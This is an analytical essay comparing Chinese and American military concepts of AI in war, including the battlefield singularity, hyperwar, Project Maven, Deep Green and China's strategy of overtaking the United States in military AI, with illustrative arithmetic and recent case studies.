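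The usual mechanism is self-improvement. Suppose engineers build an AI that can design a better AI in twelve months. Its successor is more capable and needs only six months to design the next one, which needs three. If the time keeps halving, the total is

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

In theory, an endless series of improvements fits into two years, but in practice it would run into limits such as the time it takes to build chips and power stations. Progress could still become too fast for people to follow long before it reached those limits, which is what Vinge and Kurzweil had in mind.

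An army could reach Chen's battlefield singularity with narrow machines that never improve themselves. A missile battery that reacts in half a second is too fast for its crew even if its software hasn't changed in ten years. Conversely, a self-improving AI in a laboratory wouldn't speed up any battle until someone connected it to weapons or used it to design them. Evidence that one singularity is near is therefore little reason to think the other is, though writers can obscure this by using the same word for both.

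### Zweibelson's singleton

The most far-reaching Western military version of the idea comes from Ben Zweibelson, in two articles in a Marine Corps University journal. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) borrows the term "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means a single authority at the top of human society that can solve all major problems of global coordination. Zweibelson distinguishes it from the singularity, because if machines improved themselves beyond human understanding but several rival ones remained, there would be a singularity without a singleton.

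A singleton could be a government, but no government has ever become one, and Zweibelson is mainly interested in a superintelligent AI. He thinks a singleton might end war, or the attempt to build one might cause a catastrophic war between those who had a working singleton and those still trying to make their own. Other writers call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

The second article, *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023), takes its title from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to advanced computers like slow whale song. It adds two positions to the familiar "in the loop" and "on the loop". People are "behind" the loop when an autonomous system acts and they can only react afterwards, and "under" it when a superintelligence makes every important decision for them. Zweibelson suggests this may be the last century in which humans are the main decision-makers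 on the battlefield.

He hedges this heavily. In 2023 he expected people to dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two, and he called the later stages hypothetical and possibly unattainable. A larger problem is that he never explains how an AI would go from existing to controlling every army and government, though he acknowledges that this needs more research. Without that explanation, much of the argument is true by definition, since anything that controls all of civilisation also controls its wars.

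### Hyperwar and Chen's singularity compared

Chen and the two Americans, Allen and Husain, give nearly the same reason for people being pushed out of decisions, which is competition for speed. Allen and Husain put more weight than Chen does on how cheaply an army could copy machine judgment.

The commander's role is also similar in hyperwar and the battlefield singularity. In the passage Scharre quotes, Chen writes that the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power" to machines, though by Kania's account commanders remain on the loop with final authority. In Allen and Husain's version, the commander sets the aim. Their definition goes a little further than Chen's wording, because it describes human decision-making as "almost entirely absent", while Chen writes that people must give up "most" of it.

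On escalation, these writers differ more by temperament than by country. Neither Kania's summary of Chen nor Husain's interview deals with accidental escalation. Husain discussed deterrence only in terms of how many missiles each side needs, which would have to be recalculated if AI guidance got more of them past defences. Scharre, by contrast, worries that machines could start or widen a war by mistake. The nearest Chinese counterpart is the May 2020 warning in PLA Daily about the temptation to strike first. That is a different danger, because a leader who strikes first out of fear does so deliberately.

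Chen's response is to reorganise the army around machines. Husain told American leaders that "we must be the best in AI research" and mentioned China's plan to lead the field by 2030. In *AI Will Change War*, Allen and Husain (2021) added that American forces should reorganise and adopt safer, explainable AI. They wanted these safeguards partly to preserve the American lead. Chinese officers had also worried about falling behind after AlphaGo, so each side treated the other's progress as a reason to hurry.

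### Did either side borrow?

Chen can't have taken the idea from "On Hyperwar", which didn't exist when he wrote. He could have read Adams, but nothing in Kania's summary suggests that he did.

Borrowing in the other direction is possible but unlikely. Kania's English accounts of Chen began to appear in June 2017, probably too late to influence a July magazine article. Husain told his interviewer that he and Allen had started discussing hyperwar "a few years ago", after thinking about autonomy separately, and he mentioned China only as a competitor in AI. He later gave much the same account in PRISM, a journal of the American National Defense University. His account isn't proof, because people can remember their ideas as more original than they were.

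The idea was also circulating in Washington before the article came out. OODA Loop's *Future Warfare Will Not Allow Meaningful Human Control* (January 2017) includes a passage on the plans of Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defence. It predicts that weapons will act too fast to still allow "determination by human beings".

The simplest explanation is that Chen, Allen and Husain drew independently on the same materials. All three used Boyd's loop, an American idea, and watched similar advances in AI and drones. Chen's word "singularity" also has American roots. Adams made the general argument first, in the United States, and Chen's version came before Allen and Husain's.

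### Fast engagements in slow wars

American strategists have claimed that battles that would take days or weeks could be over in hours or even minutes, according to Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020). The main objection to hyperwar is that an engagement is a small part of a war. Trucks still have to bring shells forward, engineers have to clear mines, and allied governments have to agree on what they are fighting for.

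A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. If a campaign lasts *T* days, and a share *p* of that time goes on decisions that machines could make *s* times faster, its new length is

*T* × (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

A 30-day campaign in which such decisions take up a tenth of the time would still last 27 days if machines made them instantly.

Strategic decisions are also hard because they require judgment that a faster computer doesn't supply. A president deciding whether to accept a ceasefire, for example, has to judge how the other side will use it. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson argues that AI can't reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation, and that its spread makes human involvement more important. The US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting*, quoted in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, says that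 a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation".

Recent wars mostly support the objection. Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones, yet their war had lasted more than three and a half years by late 2025. In *Achtung—Swarm!*, Bolen (2025) found that forces had so far used drones individually or in small groups, not in the massed swarms that hyperwar requires. This evidence is limited to the technology of the time, so it can't show what better swarms would do.

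An American exercise in autumn 2025 came somewhat closer to Allen and Husain's scenario. Air and surface drones launched from the USS Cooperstown sank a retired frigate, the USS Simpson, according to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026). But people in operations centres on shore coordinated the attack, so commanders were farther from the fighting but had not been replaced. The target also couldn't shoot back or jam radio signals.

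The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* offers the best reply to the objection, and it accepts most of it. It favours human judgment in planning, intelligence and logistics, and limits its case for autonomy to decisions in which the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive. If an adversary lets its machines make those decisions without human approval, a force that waits for approval will lose those exchanges.

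Losing a short, fast clash could matter a great deal even in a slow war. In a 30-day campaign, half an hour of missile fire might destroy one side's air defences, leaving its troops under air attack for the next four weeks. Leaders might also hear of a clash only after losing a ship, and then have to decide under pressure whether to retaliate.

They don't have to retaliate, though. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx on standby, and Allen and Husain could fairly cite that as a case of people being too slow. But Washington then accepted Iraq's explanation that the attack was a mistake, and the two countries did not go to war over it.

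## How Chinese analysts read the Third Offset and Project Maven

Allen and Husain wrote as private citizens, but the American government also had plans for AI in war, and its announcements gave Chinese researchers plenty of material. The Third Offset, announced in 2014, was a strategy for keeping a military lead through AI, autonomous machines and human-machine teams. Project Maven, begun in 2017, applied machine learning to drone video.

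### The two programmes

To "offset" an enemy's strength is to counter it with an advantage the enemy lacks. In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. From the 1970s it developed stealth aircraft, better sensors and guided weapons for the same purpose, and Chinese officers saw the results in the 1991 Gulf War.

By 2014 China and Russia had guided missiles too. That November the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a Defense Innovation Initiative that he hoped would grow into a third offset. Kania lists robotics, autonomous guidance and control, advanced computing and big data among the offset's technologies. The model for its human-machine teams was the "centaur", a chess term for a person who plays with a computer's help.

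Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence and a leading promoter of the Third Offset, set up Maven in April 2017. His founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017), called for the Pentagon to "move much faster" on AI.

The team's first job was to process drone video. A camera that films for 20 hours at 30 frames a second produces 2.16 million frames, most of which show nothing of interest. Maven's engineers trained software on images in which people had marked the vehicles and buildings. The software could then mark them in new footage, so an analyst could go straight to those parts. The analyst still had to work out what a truck was carrying.

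In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against their company's part in Project Maven, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The project continued and grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of military data in one program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists target management, planning and generative AI among the system's functions, alongside the original image recognition.

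### Borrowed words and two fears

According to Kania, PLA researchers followed the Third Offset closely and took some of their vocabulary from it. By 2017 PLA theorists were using the American distinction between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop. Kania also found the distinction in a Chinese patent for a system that lets one operator control several drones.

Chinese analysts also wrote about human-machine "coordination" (人机协同), "fusion" (人机融合) and "hybrid" intelligence (人机混合). Kania thinks they adapted these ideas mainly from American writings and did not always define them. A pilot who gives orders to a drone flying beside him could count as "coordination" or "fusion", depending on the author.

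One of the two fears behind much of this attention was of another "generational gap", a fear that had also surfaced after AlphaGo's victory. An air force a generation behind may lose even with well-trained pilots and plenty of aircraft, because the other side sees its planes first. Kania writes that PLA officers measured themselves against the United States, which they called the "powerful adversary" (强敌).

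The other fear was of a "technological surprise attack", in which an enemy suddenly uses a weapon the defender hasn't prepared for. A general staff can watch a generational gap open over years, but a surprise might come from a programme that looked like one research project among hundreds. This gave the PLA a reason to read about all of those projects.

The PLA's list of uses for AI ended up close to the American one. Its writers expected intelligent unmanned weapons, software to support commanders, and technology to extend soldiers' stamina, skill and intellect. But Kania found a difference in emphasis, with the PLA seeming especially interested in simulation, war games, training and help for commanders. This focus suits an army with no recent war to learn from, and it may explain why PLA researchers were so interested in an American project that was already old.

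### Deep Green

In the 2000s, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran a project called Deep Green to help commanders by predicting how a battle might go. Kania found that PLA authors had analysed it closely in several articles.

In DARPA's design, the commander sketched his plan on a digital map, and software turned the sketch into instructions for simulated units. A fast simulator then ran the plan against different enemy plans to build a tree of possible futures. As reports arrived from the real battle, another program revised the odds of each future and alerted the commander to decisions he would soon have to make.

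The tree grows quickly. If each side has three choices at each of five moments, there are nine combinations at each moment and 9⁵ = 59,049 possible futures. A staff can't discuss them all, but incoming reports make most of them unlikely.

Suppose the software gives a 50 per cent chance that the enemy will attack over a bridge, 30 per cent that he will attack across a ford and 20 per cent that he will stay put. A drone then sees trucks with bridging equipment driving towards the ford. The software assumes an 80 per cent chance of such a sighting if the enemy plans to use the ford, and 10 per cent otherwise. The new probability of an attack at the ford is

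(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 77%

The commander can move his guns before the attack begins. DARPA aimed to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle", a phrase Kania quotes.

The calculation depends on the 80 and 10 per cent being accurate, though. If the enemy likes decoys and would send the trucks to the ford whatever he was planning, the sighting is equally likely in all three cases and the odds should stay at 50, 30 and 20. Someone has to supply the software's assumptions about the enemy, and a clever enemy will try to mislead that person.

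The complete system never reached American brigades. PLA researchers were studying what DARPA had hoped to build, and it was easier to learn this from published descriptions than to learn whether the system would have worked. In 2017, Kania thought the PLA might be able to develop a comparable system in the foreseeable future. The "digital chief of staff" tested in 2026 has a narrower function, but it is also designed to warn commanders of problems before they occur.

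### Liu and Li on American strategy

Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao, two civilians at Shanghai International Studies University, offer a later and much fuller reading. Their 2024 paper, *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, describes how AI is reshaping American military strategy and what China should do about it. They think Washington is motivated by a desire to exploit a technological revolution, a belief that its military lead is shrinking, and a long habit of trying to win wars with better technology.

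In their account of the Third Offset, they mistranslate "offset" as 开启 ("to open" or "to launch"), with the English word in brackets. The usual Chinese translation is 抵消, which means "to cancel out". A reader who doesn't know English could miss that the strategy was meant to cancel out the strengths of rivals such as China.

Much of the article lists American plans and offices. DARPA promised more than $2 billion for AI research in 2018. The Pentagon opened a joint AI centre that year, merged it into a larger office in 2022 and set up a group for generative AI in 2023. Liu and Li also report that the military research budget rose from $112 billion to $130.1 billion in a single year, though only part of that was for AI.

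Liu and Li never mention Maven by name, but they describe Smart Sensor, a similar Pentagon project to process video on board a drone. They predict an age of "algorithmic warfare" (算法战争), in which good data and fast computing matter more than numbers, equipment and supplies. Robert Work had put almost the same phrase in the official name of the Maven team. Liu and Li take the point about data and algorithms from a Chinese article on American AI strategy, so the phrase may well have come to them indirectly from Washington.

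The idea that algorithms decide wars has a broader history in Chinese writing. Liu and Li draw a surprisingly hopeful conclusion from it for weaker countries. They argue that AI has played an essential part in helping Ukraine hold out against Russia, and mention Ukraine's use of drones and of facial recognition against Russian commanders. Their account overlooks how much Ukraine has depended on artillery shells, foreign money and soldiers in trenches.

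### Does AI weaken nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence works if each side believes an attack would bring devastating retaliation. Liu and Li argue that AI could upset this balance. They start with autonomous weapons, which might carry out a surprise first strike that nobody can trace. A government can't threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify, so Liu and Li conclude that deterrence theory doesn't apply to such weapons.

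That goes too far, because satellites can see a large missile launch and very few countries could attempt to destroy another's nuclear forces. If someone tried it against China, Beijing would have a short list of suspects. The argument works better for smaller attacks, such as a cyberattack on a warning radar or a drone that damages a submarine in port. An unidentified attacker could do that kind of damage several times without giving the victim a clear reason to retaliate.

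Liu and Li add that new technology gives states more ways to attack one another, and that the difficulty of tracing attacks encourages them to try. Lastly, they argue that because the race is winner-takes-all, no great power will accept second place and each will build more and stronger systems, which makes a loss of control more likely.

These analysts leave out the danger that many nuclear strategists consider greater, that AI could search enough satellite images and sonar recordings to find nearly all of a country's hidden nuclear missiles. Countries hide missiles on submarines and trucks because deterrence depends on some weapons surviving a first strike. An attacker that could find nearly all of them might hope to destroy them at once, and even a false belief that it could do so would be dangerous.

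Jia and Wang, the scholars who see AI as a component of informatized war, had concluded in 2020 that AI leaves nuclear deterrence stable. Liu and Li don't discuss Jia and Wang's article. The two pairs disagree partly because Jia and Wang were thinking of software that processes data by definite rules, while Liu and Li were thinking of weapons that might attack on their own.

### The air campaign against Iran

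On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. They hit more than 2,000 targets within a week, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

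Striking a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, is not necessarily hyperwar, because planners could have chosen many of the targets weeks earlier. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, wrote that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, but that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes him and adds that 20 people in an American army corps had earlier used Maven to do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003.

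*深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？*, from the Sichuan newspaper app 川观新闻, called the US-Iran conflict the first war in history with large AI models in the command centre. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British think tank RUSI, notes, however, that American and Israeli forces already knew the principles behind such tools.

In June, China Newsweek's *这个“杀手”太冷了* (2026) said that intelligent technology had made it normal to destroy enemy leaders as soon as they were found. Its main example was the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of senior officials on the first day. But it also listed a Russian general killed by a bomb in a scooter and the exploding pagers that Israel used against Hezbollah. Those attacks required patient sabotage and may have had little to do with AI.

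The Chinese news site Guancha.cn criticised how America and Israel used AI against Iran, if the Russian digest *Chinese Military Studies Iran War to Prepare for Taiwan Conflict*, from Pravda.ru, summarises it correctly. Guancha.cn said Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic-surveillance network and used AI to reconstruct the movements of Iran's leaders. It said the AI did not account for Iran's decentralised command, which allowed units to keep fighting after their leaders were dead. Guancha.cn blamed American analysts for giving the software the wrong task. A machine can be good at finding the supreme leader, but someone must first consider whether killing him will stop the missiles.

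The worst episode was a strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February, which killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils, by Klare's account. In September 中华网's *美军战争初期袭击伊朗女子学校致百余人死亡，被曝当时用了AI技术* (2026) reported that American forces had used AI in deciding to attack the school. The report doesn't establish that AI caused the mistake, which an out-of-date map or a careless officer could also have caused. But the strike is hard to reconcile with Liu and Li's claim, two years earlier, that precision strikes let the United States reach its military goals with almost no civilian casualties.

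The PLA's public comment was different. Its news media centre posted a graphic of "Five Lessons" from the strikes, which The Cipher Brief's *China's Military* reproduces in full. The centre warned against the enemy within, blind faith in peace and the illusion of victory, and praised superior firepower and self-reliance. AI is absent from the list. The graphic has only 27 words, and the PLA may prefer to keep its technical conclusions private, but whoever wrote it gave political loyalty priority over AI.

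Fu Qianshao, a retired Chinese air force colonel, told CNN that Iran had found ways around American anti-missile systems, so China must find the weak points in its own defences and protect its airfields and ports. Lendon, Zhuang and Chang (2026) report in *US experience fighting Iran offers lessons for China, experts say* that analysts attribute Iran's success partly to cheap drones and missiles built with fairly primitive technology. An airfield commander worried about such weapons might give guns and concrete priority over a language model.

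### The mirror problem

Chinese and American authors each cite the other side's ambitions as a reason to develop AI faster. In his Maven memo, Work justified the project by pointing to "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", and RTÉ reports that he feared falling behind China. At about the same time, PLA officers worried about a generational gap with the United States. Liu and Li quote American strategy papers that name China as the main competitor, then advise China to speed up its AI industry, prepare for trouble and also talk to Washington.

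American and Chinese analysts study each other's strategic thinking. The Center for a New American Security in Washington published Kania's account of how the PLA studied the Third Offset, with a preface by Paul Scharre. Seven years later, Liu and Li cited two other reports from the think tank, one co-written by Scharre, as evidence of American intentions. They also based part of their argument that AI weakens deterrence on a Chinese article about a RAND report, so that fear has partly American origins.

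Liu and Li say the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy plays up Chinese and Russian investment. But they are much less suspicious when American officials describe their own forces, and they accept that AI projects have greatly improved American intelligence work. Pentagon officials have reasons to exaggerate in both cases, because they want Congress to pay for the programme and Beijing to believe it works.

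Exaggeration like this can drive an arms race even if neither side wants to be ahead. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of some capability, and each wants only to match the other but overestimates it by 20 per cent. Both build up to 120, and if they keep overestimating by the same proportion, they go on to 144, 173 and then 207. Both have then doubled their forces, and each can cite the other's growth as proof that its estimates were right.

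News about the Iran war is open to the same distortion. 中华网 took its report on the school from Bloomberg, so the report is evidence of what Chinese readers hear about American AI, not of anything the PLA discovered for itself. Americans also fill gaps in what they know about China. *What is the Chinese military thinking about the Iran war?* (Singer, 2026) presents a memo that a senior PLA analyst might write. Singer says the memo is imaginary, but a careless reader could still quote it as Chinese thinking.

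The Chinese texts are still useful evidence, because an army can copy a plan from a foreign press release and then carry it out. The most informative passages are probably those in which Chinese authors discuss ideas that weren't fashionable in America at the time. For example, no American publicity campaign was promoting Deep Green in 2017, so the PLA's interest in it suggests a real wish for machines that advise commanders. The drone patent is also useful, because somebody had to design a system before applying for it, though a patent doesn't show that the PLA ever bought one.

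## AI as a chance to overtake the United States

American programmes made Chinese officers afraid of falling further behind, but some also saw AI as a chance to get ahead. In March 2017, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi said that the military faced a disruptive technology and that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". He said it had to seize the chance to "overtake on the bend" (弯道超车).

Liu directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission and was speaking as a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature. China Military Online published his remarks on 7 March, and the English wording comes from Kania's 2017 report. Liu's position gives the statement more weight than Chen Hanghui's essay from an army command college, though a deputy's comments on a military website are not orders. Liu expected AI to change the PLA's units, equipment and ways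 of fighting deeply enough to cause a military revolution.

The phrase "overtake on the bend" comes from driving. On a straight road the faster car stays in front, but on a bend it has to brake, and a driver who takes the corner better can pass. Kania translates the phrase as "change paradigms" in Liu's statement and elsewhere as "cutting corners", which suggests careless work in English. Liu didn't coin the phrase, which had already appeared in a June 2016 PLA Daily headline about how defence technology could overtake on the bend. Some writers also use "changing lanes to overtake" (换道超车), which may describe the idea better, because the aim is to compete in a new technology instead of chasing the leader in the old one.

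### Trump cards

The PLA's earlier answer to a stronger enemy was to develop "trump card" weapons (杀手锏), which didn't require China to lead in anything. The term, also translated as "assassin's mace", alludes to a folktale in which such a weapon disables a stronger enemy through a trick. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it an accident, but Chinese leaders doubted that such a sophisticated military could make that mistake. According to The Strategy Bridge's *杀手锏 and 跨越发展*, another 2017 article by Kania, the Central Military Commission reportedly held an emergency meeting and decided to speed up work on trump card weapons. Jiang Zemin, who then chaired the Commission, reportedly said, "what the enemy is most fearful of, this is what we should be developing."

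The secret programme that followed, the 995 Plan, reportedly produced the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit aircraft carriers. China also developed weapons against satellites and computer networks, on which American forces depend. It could threaten American carriers and satellites without having better ones of its own. Kania thinks the approach largely worked, because American forces can no longer operate as freely in the seas near China.

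Overtaking the United States is a more ambitious aim than finding a trump card, because China has to be better at the same technology rather than exploit a weak point in what the United States has built. In *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*, Kania (2021) writes that the PLA seeks "not only to equal but also to overtake" the American military. The two aims can overlap, since a drone swarm that overwhelms a carrier's defences would be a trump card that uses AI.

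### The latecomer's argument

The remarks Kania quotes from Liu contain only part of the case for overtaking. Two researchers at a Taiwanese defence institute, Chai Wen-chung and Hsieh Pei-shiue (2024), in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, supply much of the rest. Together with Kania's account, their assessment gives an argument with four steps:

1. The PLA missed much of the information revolution, and copying the United States won't close the gap, because the Americans keep moving too.
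2. A new kind of war makes the leader's existing equipment less valuable.
3. A latecomer has less invested in the old equipment, so it can change sooner.
4. China has the data, the talent and the state direction to make the change.

Chai and Hsieh base the first step on history. China's early weapons industry depended on the Soviet Union, which withdrew its experts after the two countries fell out. China then imported weapons and copied them without fully mastering the technology. By the time it had copied one generation, the leading countries were working on the next. Chai and Hsieh see no chance of China overtaking them in mature fields such as mechanical engineering and electronics. Military AI was still young, so China could start at about the same time as everyone else. They call this a "window of opportunity" (機會之窗).

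In October 2017 Liu himself called military AI a rare strategic opportunity for China to innovate its way past others.

Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, carried a similar appeal. China Policy's *military AI key to future wars*, a short English digest, reports that an expert there urged China to "overtake on the bend" in international defence competition. The digest doesn't name the expert, but it does name Shi Haiming, an associate professor at the National University of Defense Technology, who described AI as a cluster of technologies that would upgrade the entire military chain. If Shi was the expert, his version was less dramatic than Liu's. The newspaper's recommendations are mostly administrative: schedules, better regulation, research projects, AI in military training, and technical standards that suit both civilian and military users.

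### Does a new technology cancel the old lead?

The historical evidence for the second step is mixed. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much faster and better armed that it made every older one obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany then had far fewer modern ships to match, and it tried to do so. But Britain had more shipyards, and it still had the larger modern fleet when war began in 1914.

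The tank is a better case for Liu. Britain first used tanks in 1916, and the peace treaty after the First World War banned Germany from having any. Yet in 1940 German armoured divisions helped to defeat France in six weeks. The French had plenty of tanks, some with thicker armour than the German ones. The Germans gained more from organisation than from the machine itself, because they had put radios in their tanks and used them in concentrated formations.

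The Soviet experience is a warning for China. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, saw that sensors, computers and guided weapons would transform war. Soviet theorists understood this at least as early as most Americans did. But Soviet industry lagged badly in microelectronics, and the United States showed what such weapons could do in the 1991 Gulf War.

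China's own best example of overtaking rivals by switching to a new technology is the electric car. Chinese firms spent decades trying to match foreign petrol engines, then became leaders in electric cars. But those firms could sell millions of cars and learn from customers' complaints, while an army may have to wait decades for a war that tests its ideas.

The effect of a new technology depends on how much value the old equipment keeps. Suppose the leader's existing forces are worth 100 units and the latecomer's 40. The latecomer invests heavily in AI weapons and has 30 units of them, against the leader's 10. If old equipment keeps a share *k* of its value, the latecomer is ahead when

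40*k* + 30 > 100*k* + 10

which means *k* must be below one third. If old equipment loses half its value, the leader is still ahead, by 60 to 50.

AI could also make old equipment more valuable. Better software can help existing satellites find ships or fighters avoid missiles. If *k* rises to 1.2, the leader's advantage grows from 40 units to 52. This fits Jia and Wang's view that AI mainly improves informatized forces, though the cheaper unmanned weapons they expect could help the weaker side. The balance probably differs by weapon. For example, cheap drones may make large surface ships less valuable but communications satellites more important.

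### Less to lose, but less to build on

The third step is the assumption that success makes the leader slow to change. An air force with thousands of trained pilots, and former pilots among its generals, has reasons to doubt that it should buy drones, while a newcomer doesn't have to overcome that resistance.

China is less of a newcomer than it was in 1999, and each success in catching up gives it more to lose in the next disruption. It has since built aircraft carriers and stealth fighters, and some of its officers and factories now benefit from building more.

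Some Americans now make the latecomer's argument for their own country. RAND's *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* recommends pursuing new breakthroughs with allies because China has built "powerful systemic advantages" in current technologies. If both countries believe they are behind in something important, both can try to leapfrog, and the approach gives neither a special advantage.

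Having few older systems can also be a handicap, because AI needs sensors to supply data and networks to carry them, and both came with the information revolution that the PLA partly missed. If a drone's radio can't communicate with the nearest missile battery, a better algorithm will help the drone identify a warship more quickly, but the battery still won't know where to fire.

Chai and Hsieh consider this a serious problem for the PLA. No country can afford to give its whole military new equipment at once, so old and new systems have to work together. They cite the Kosovo war, in which other NATO members struggled to operate with American aircraft even though the alliance had spent half a century agreeing on common standards. In November 2020 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization and made major progress in informatization, but Chai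 and Hsieh point out that he didn't mention any progress in combining the two.

Wang Huaimin (2024), a computer scientist at the National University of Defense Technology, describes each stage as growing out of the one before in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑*. The mechanized age produced the computer, which overcame the limits of mechanization, and the informatized age produced AI. Wang sees both continuity and disruption in this sequence. In his account, a military can move through a stage quickly but can't easily skip one.

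By December 2017 Liu was saying something similar. He wanted AI to build on the PLA's existing mechanization and informatization and to improve both. This was more cautious than his slogan from March, and more plausible, because software can sometimes make up for poor equipment. Chai and Hsieh give the example of an older vehicle or aircraft that gets better battlefield awareness and more accurate fire from added AI. But the upgraded equipment still has to be connected to the rest of the force.

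### Data, talent and the state

Much of the optimism in 2017 rested on data. Kania cited a forecast that China would hold 20 per cent of the world's data by 2020 and 30 per cent by 2030. These figures count all kinds of data, most of which is useless to an army. Shopping records, for example, wouldn't help train a program to recognise the sound of an American submarine. Kania also noted that artificially generated data might make large collections less of an advantage.

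On talent, she cited LinkedIn figures from early 2017 showing 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China. LinkedIn had far fewer members in China, so the comparison probably exaggerated the gap. The trend also favoured China. Chai and Hsieh cite an American projection that by 2025 China would produce twice as many doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as the United States.

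Those graduates don't necessarily join the PLA. Chai and Hsieh write that military researchers used to earn so much less than people in private companies that some took second jobs, occasionally in petty cybercrime. The PLA now pays allowances to keep its best scientists. Private firms also have little enthusiasm for military AI projects, because the market is small and the work could damage their reputation abroad or bring foreign sanctions.

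State direction is the strongest part of the fourth step. The government's 2017 AI plan set targets for China to keep pace with the world's leaders by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for AI to move between civilian and military use.

Chinese advocates of such plans have a precedent in "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite in the 1960s and 1970s. *AI proposals at Two Sessions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a report that Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed giving AGI the same priority. The programme showed that a poor country could succeed by concentrating its scientists on a few goals. But other countries had already exploded bombs and launched satellites, so Chinese engineers knew both were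 possible. A country trying to overtake the leader has no such proof, and its planners may fund the wrong approach.

### How far behind is China?

Computing power is the most obvious obstacle. Chai and Hsieh report that PLA theorists regard it as the core of intelligentized war and think it affects the outcome more than firepower, mobility and information combined. By that standard, a shortage of advanced chips is a serious weakness. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China.

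Epoch AI, an American research group, studied about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025. The United States had around 75 per cent of their combined performance and China around 15 per cent. The estimate covers only machines that Epoch could identify, perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total capacity. It also counts machines by location, so China's share excludes any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

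The gap between the models looks smaller. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests of general ability, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months from 2023 to 2025. Neither figure measures military AI, and a high score in mathematics or programming is weak evidence of how well a model would plan an air defence.

A country can stay close behind with fewer chips because it can learn from the leader's published work and products. But if China's lag remains at seven months, it will never overtake the United States.

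China could still put better AI into its forces than the United States if it adopted new models faster. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, and the PLA takes 24 months to put a new model into its command posts while the Pentagon takes 36. The PLA would then be using a model equivalent to an American one from 31 months earlier, which would put it five months ahead of American officers using a 36-month-old model.

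This is probably the best version of Liu's argument, because it needs only a faster military bureaucracy. So far there is little sign of one. As of late 2024, Chai and Hsieh had found no public evidence that the PLA had set up a unit to test its theories of intelligentized war, though it may have done so secretly. American forces, by contrast, used Maven against Iran in 2026.

Taiwanese analysts differ on the gap between China and the United States. *Intelligence under China's "Dream of a Strong Army"* (2022), an article in a Taiwanese military journal, concludes that China has largely closed the gap in AI research and development. Chai and Hsieh, writing two years later, say that China can't catch up in military AI in the short term, partly because of American restrictions on technology. Both could be right, since good research doesn't automatically produce good weapons. The 2022 article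 also came out in the same month as the American chip restrictions, too early to assess their effect.

Chai and Hsieh still see the PLA's plans as a growing threat to Taiwan. They expect the PLA to make up for its lag by concentrating on particular kinds of operation, or by combining the weapons it already has in new ways. This approach is much closer to a trump card than to overtaking on the bend. To threaten a carrier near Taiwan, the PLA would need enough drones and missiles, and software good enough to guide them, but not more computing power than the United States.

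## Intelligence superiority and the contest of algorithms

Some PLA writers believe that the side with better software and clearer thinking can gain a kind of command over the enemy, which they call 制智权, or "intelligence superiority". The three characters mean "control", "intellect" and "power", and the term follows the pattern of the Chinese words for command of the sea (制海权), of the air (制空权) and of information (制信息权).

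A navy that commands the sea can move its own troops by ship and stop the enemy from doing the same. Once aircraft could sink ships, navies also needed command of the air, and once aircraft relied on radar and radio, air forces needed command of information. Intelligence superiority adds another step because, if both sides collect more data than their officers can read, the side that makes sense of it first has the advantage.

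Intelligence superiority is harder to observe than other forms of command, such as command of the sea. An admiral can tell who commands a strait by watching whose ships still sail through it, but nobody can directly observe which side's headquarters is thinking better. A theorist who infers better thinking from a victory, and then uses it to explain that victory, is reasoning in a circle.

### Machine reasoning or the enemy's mind

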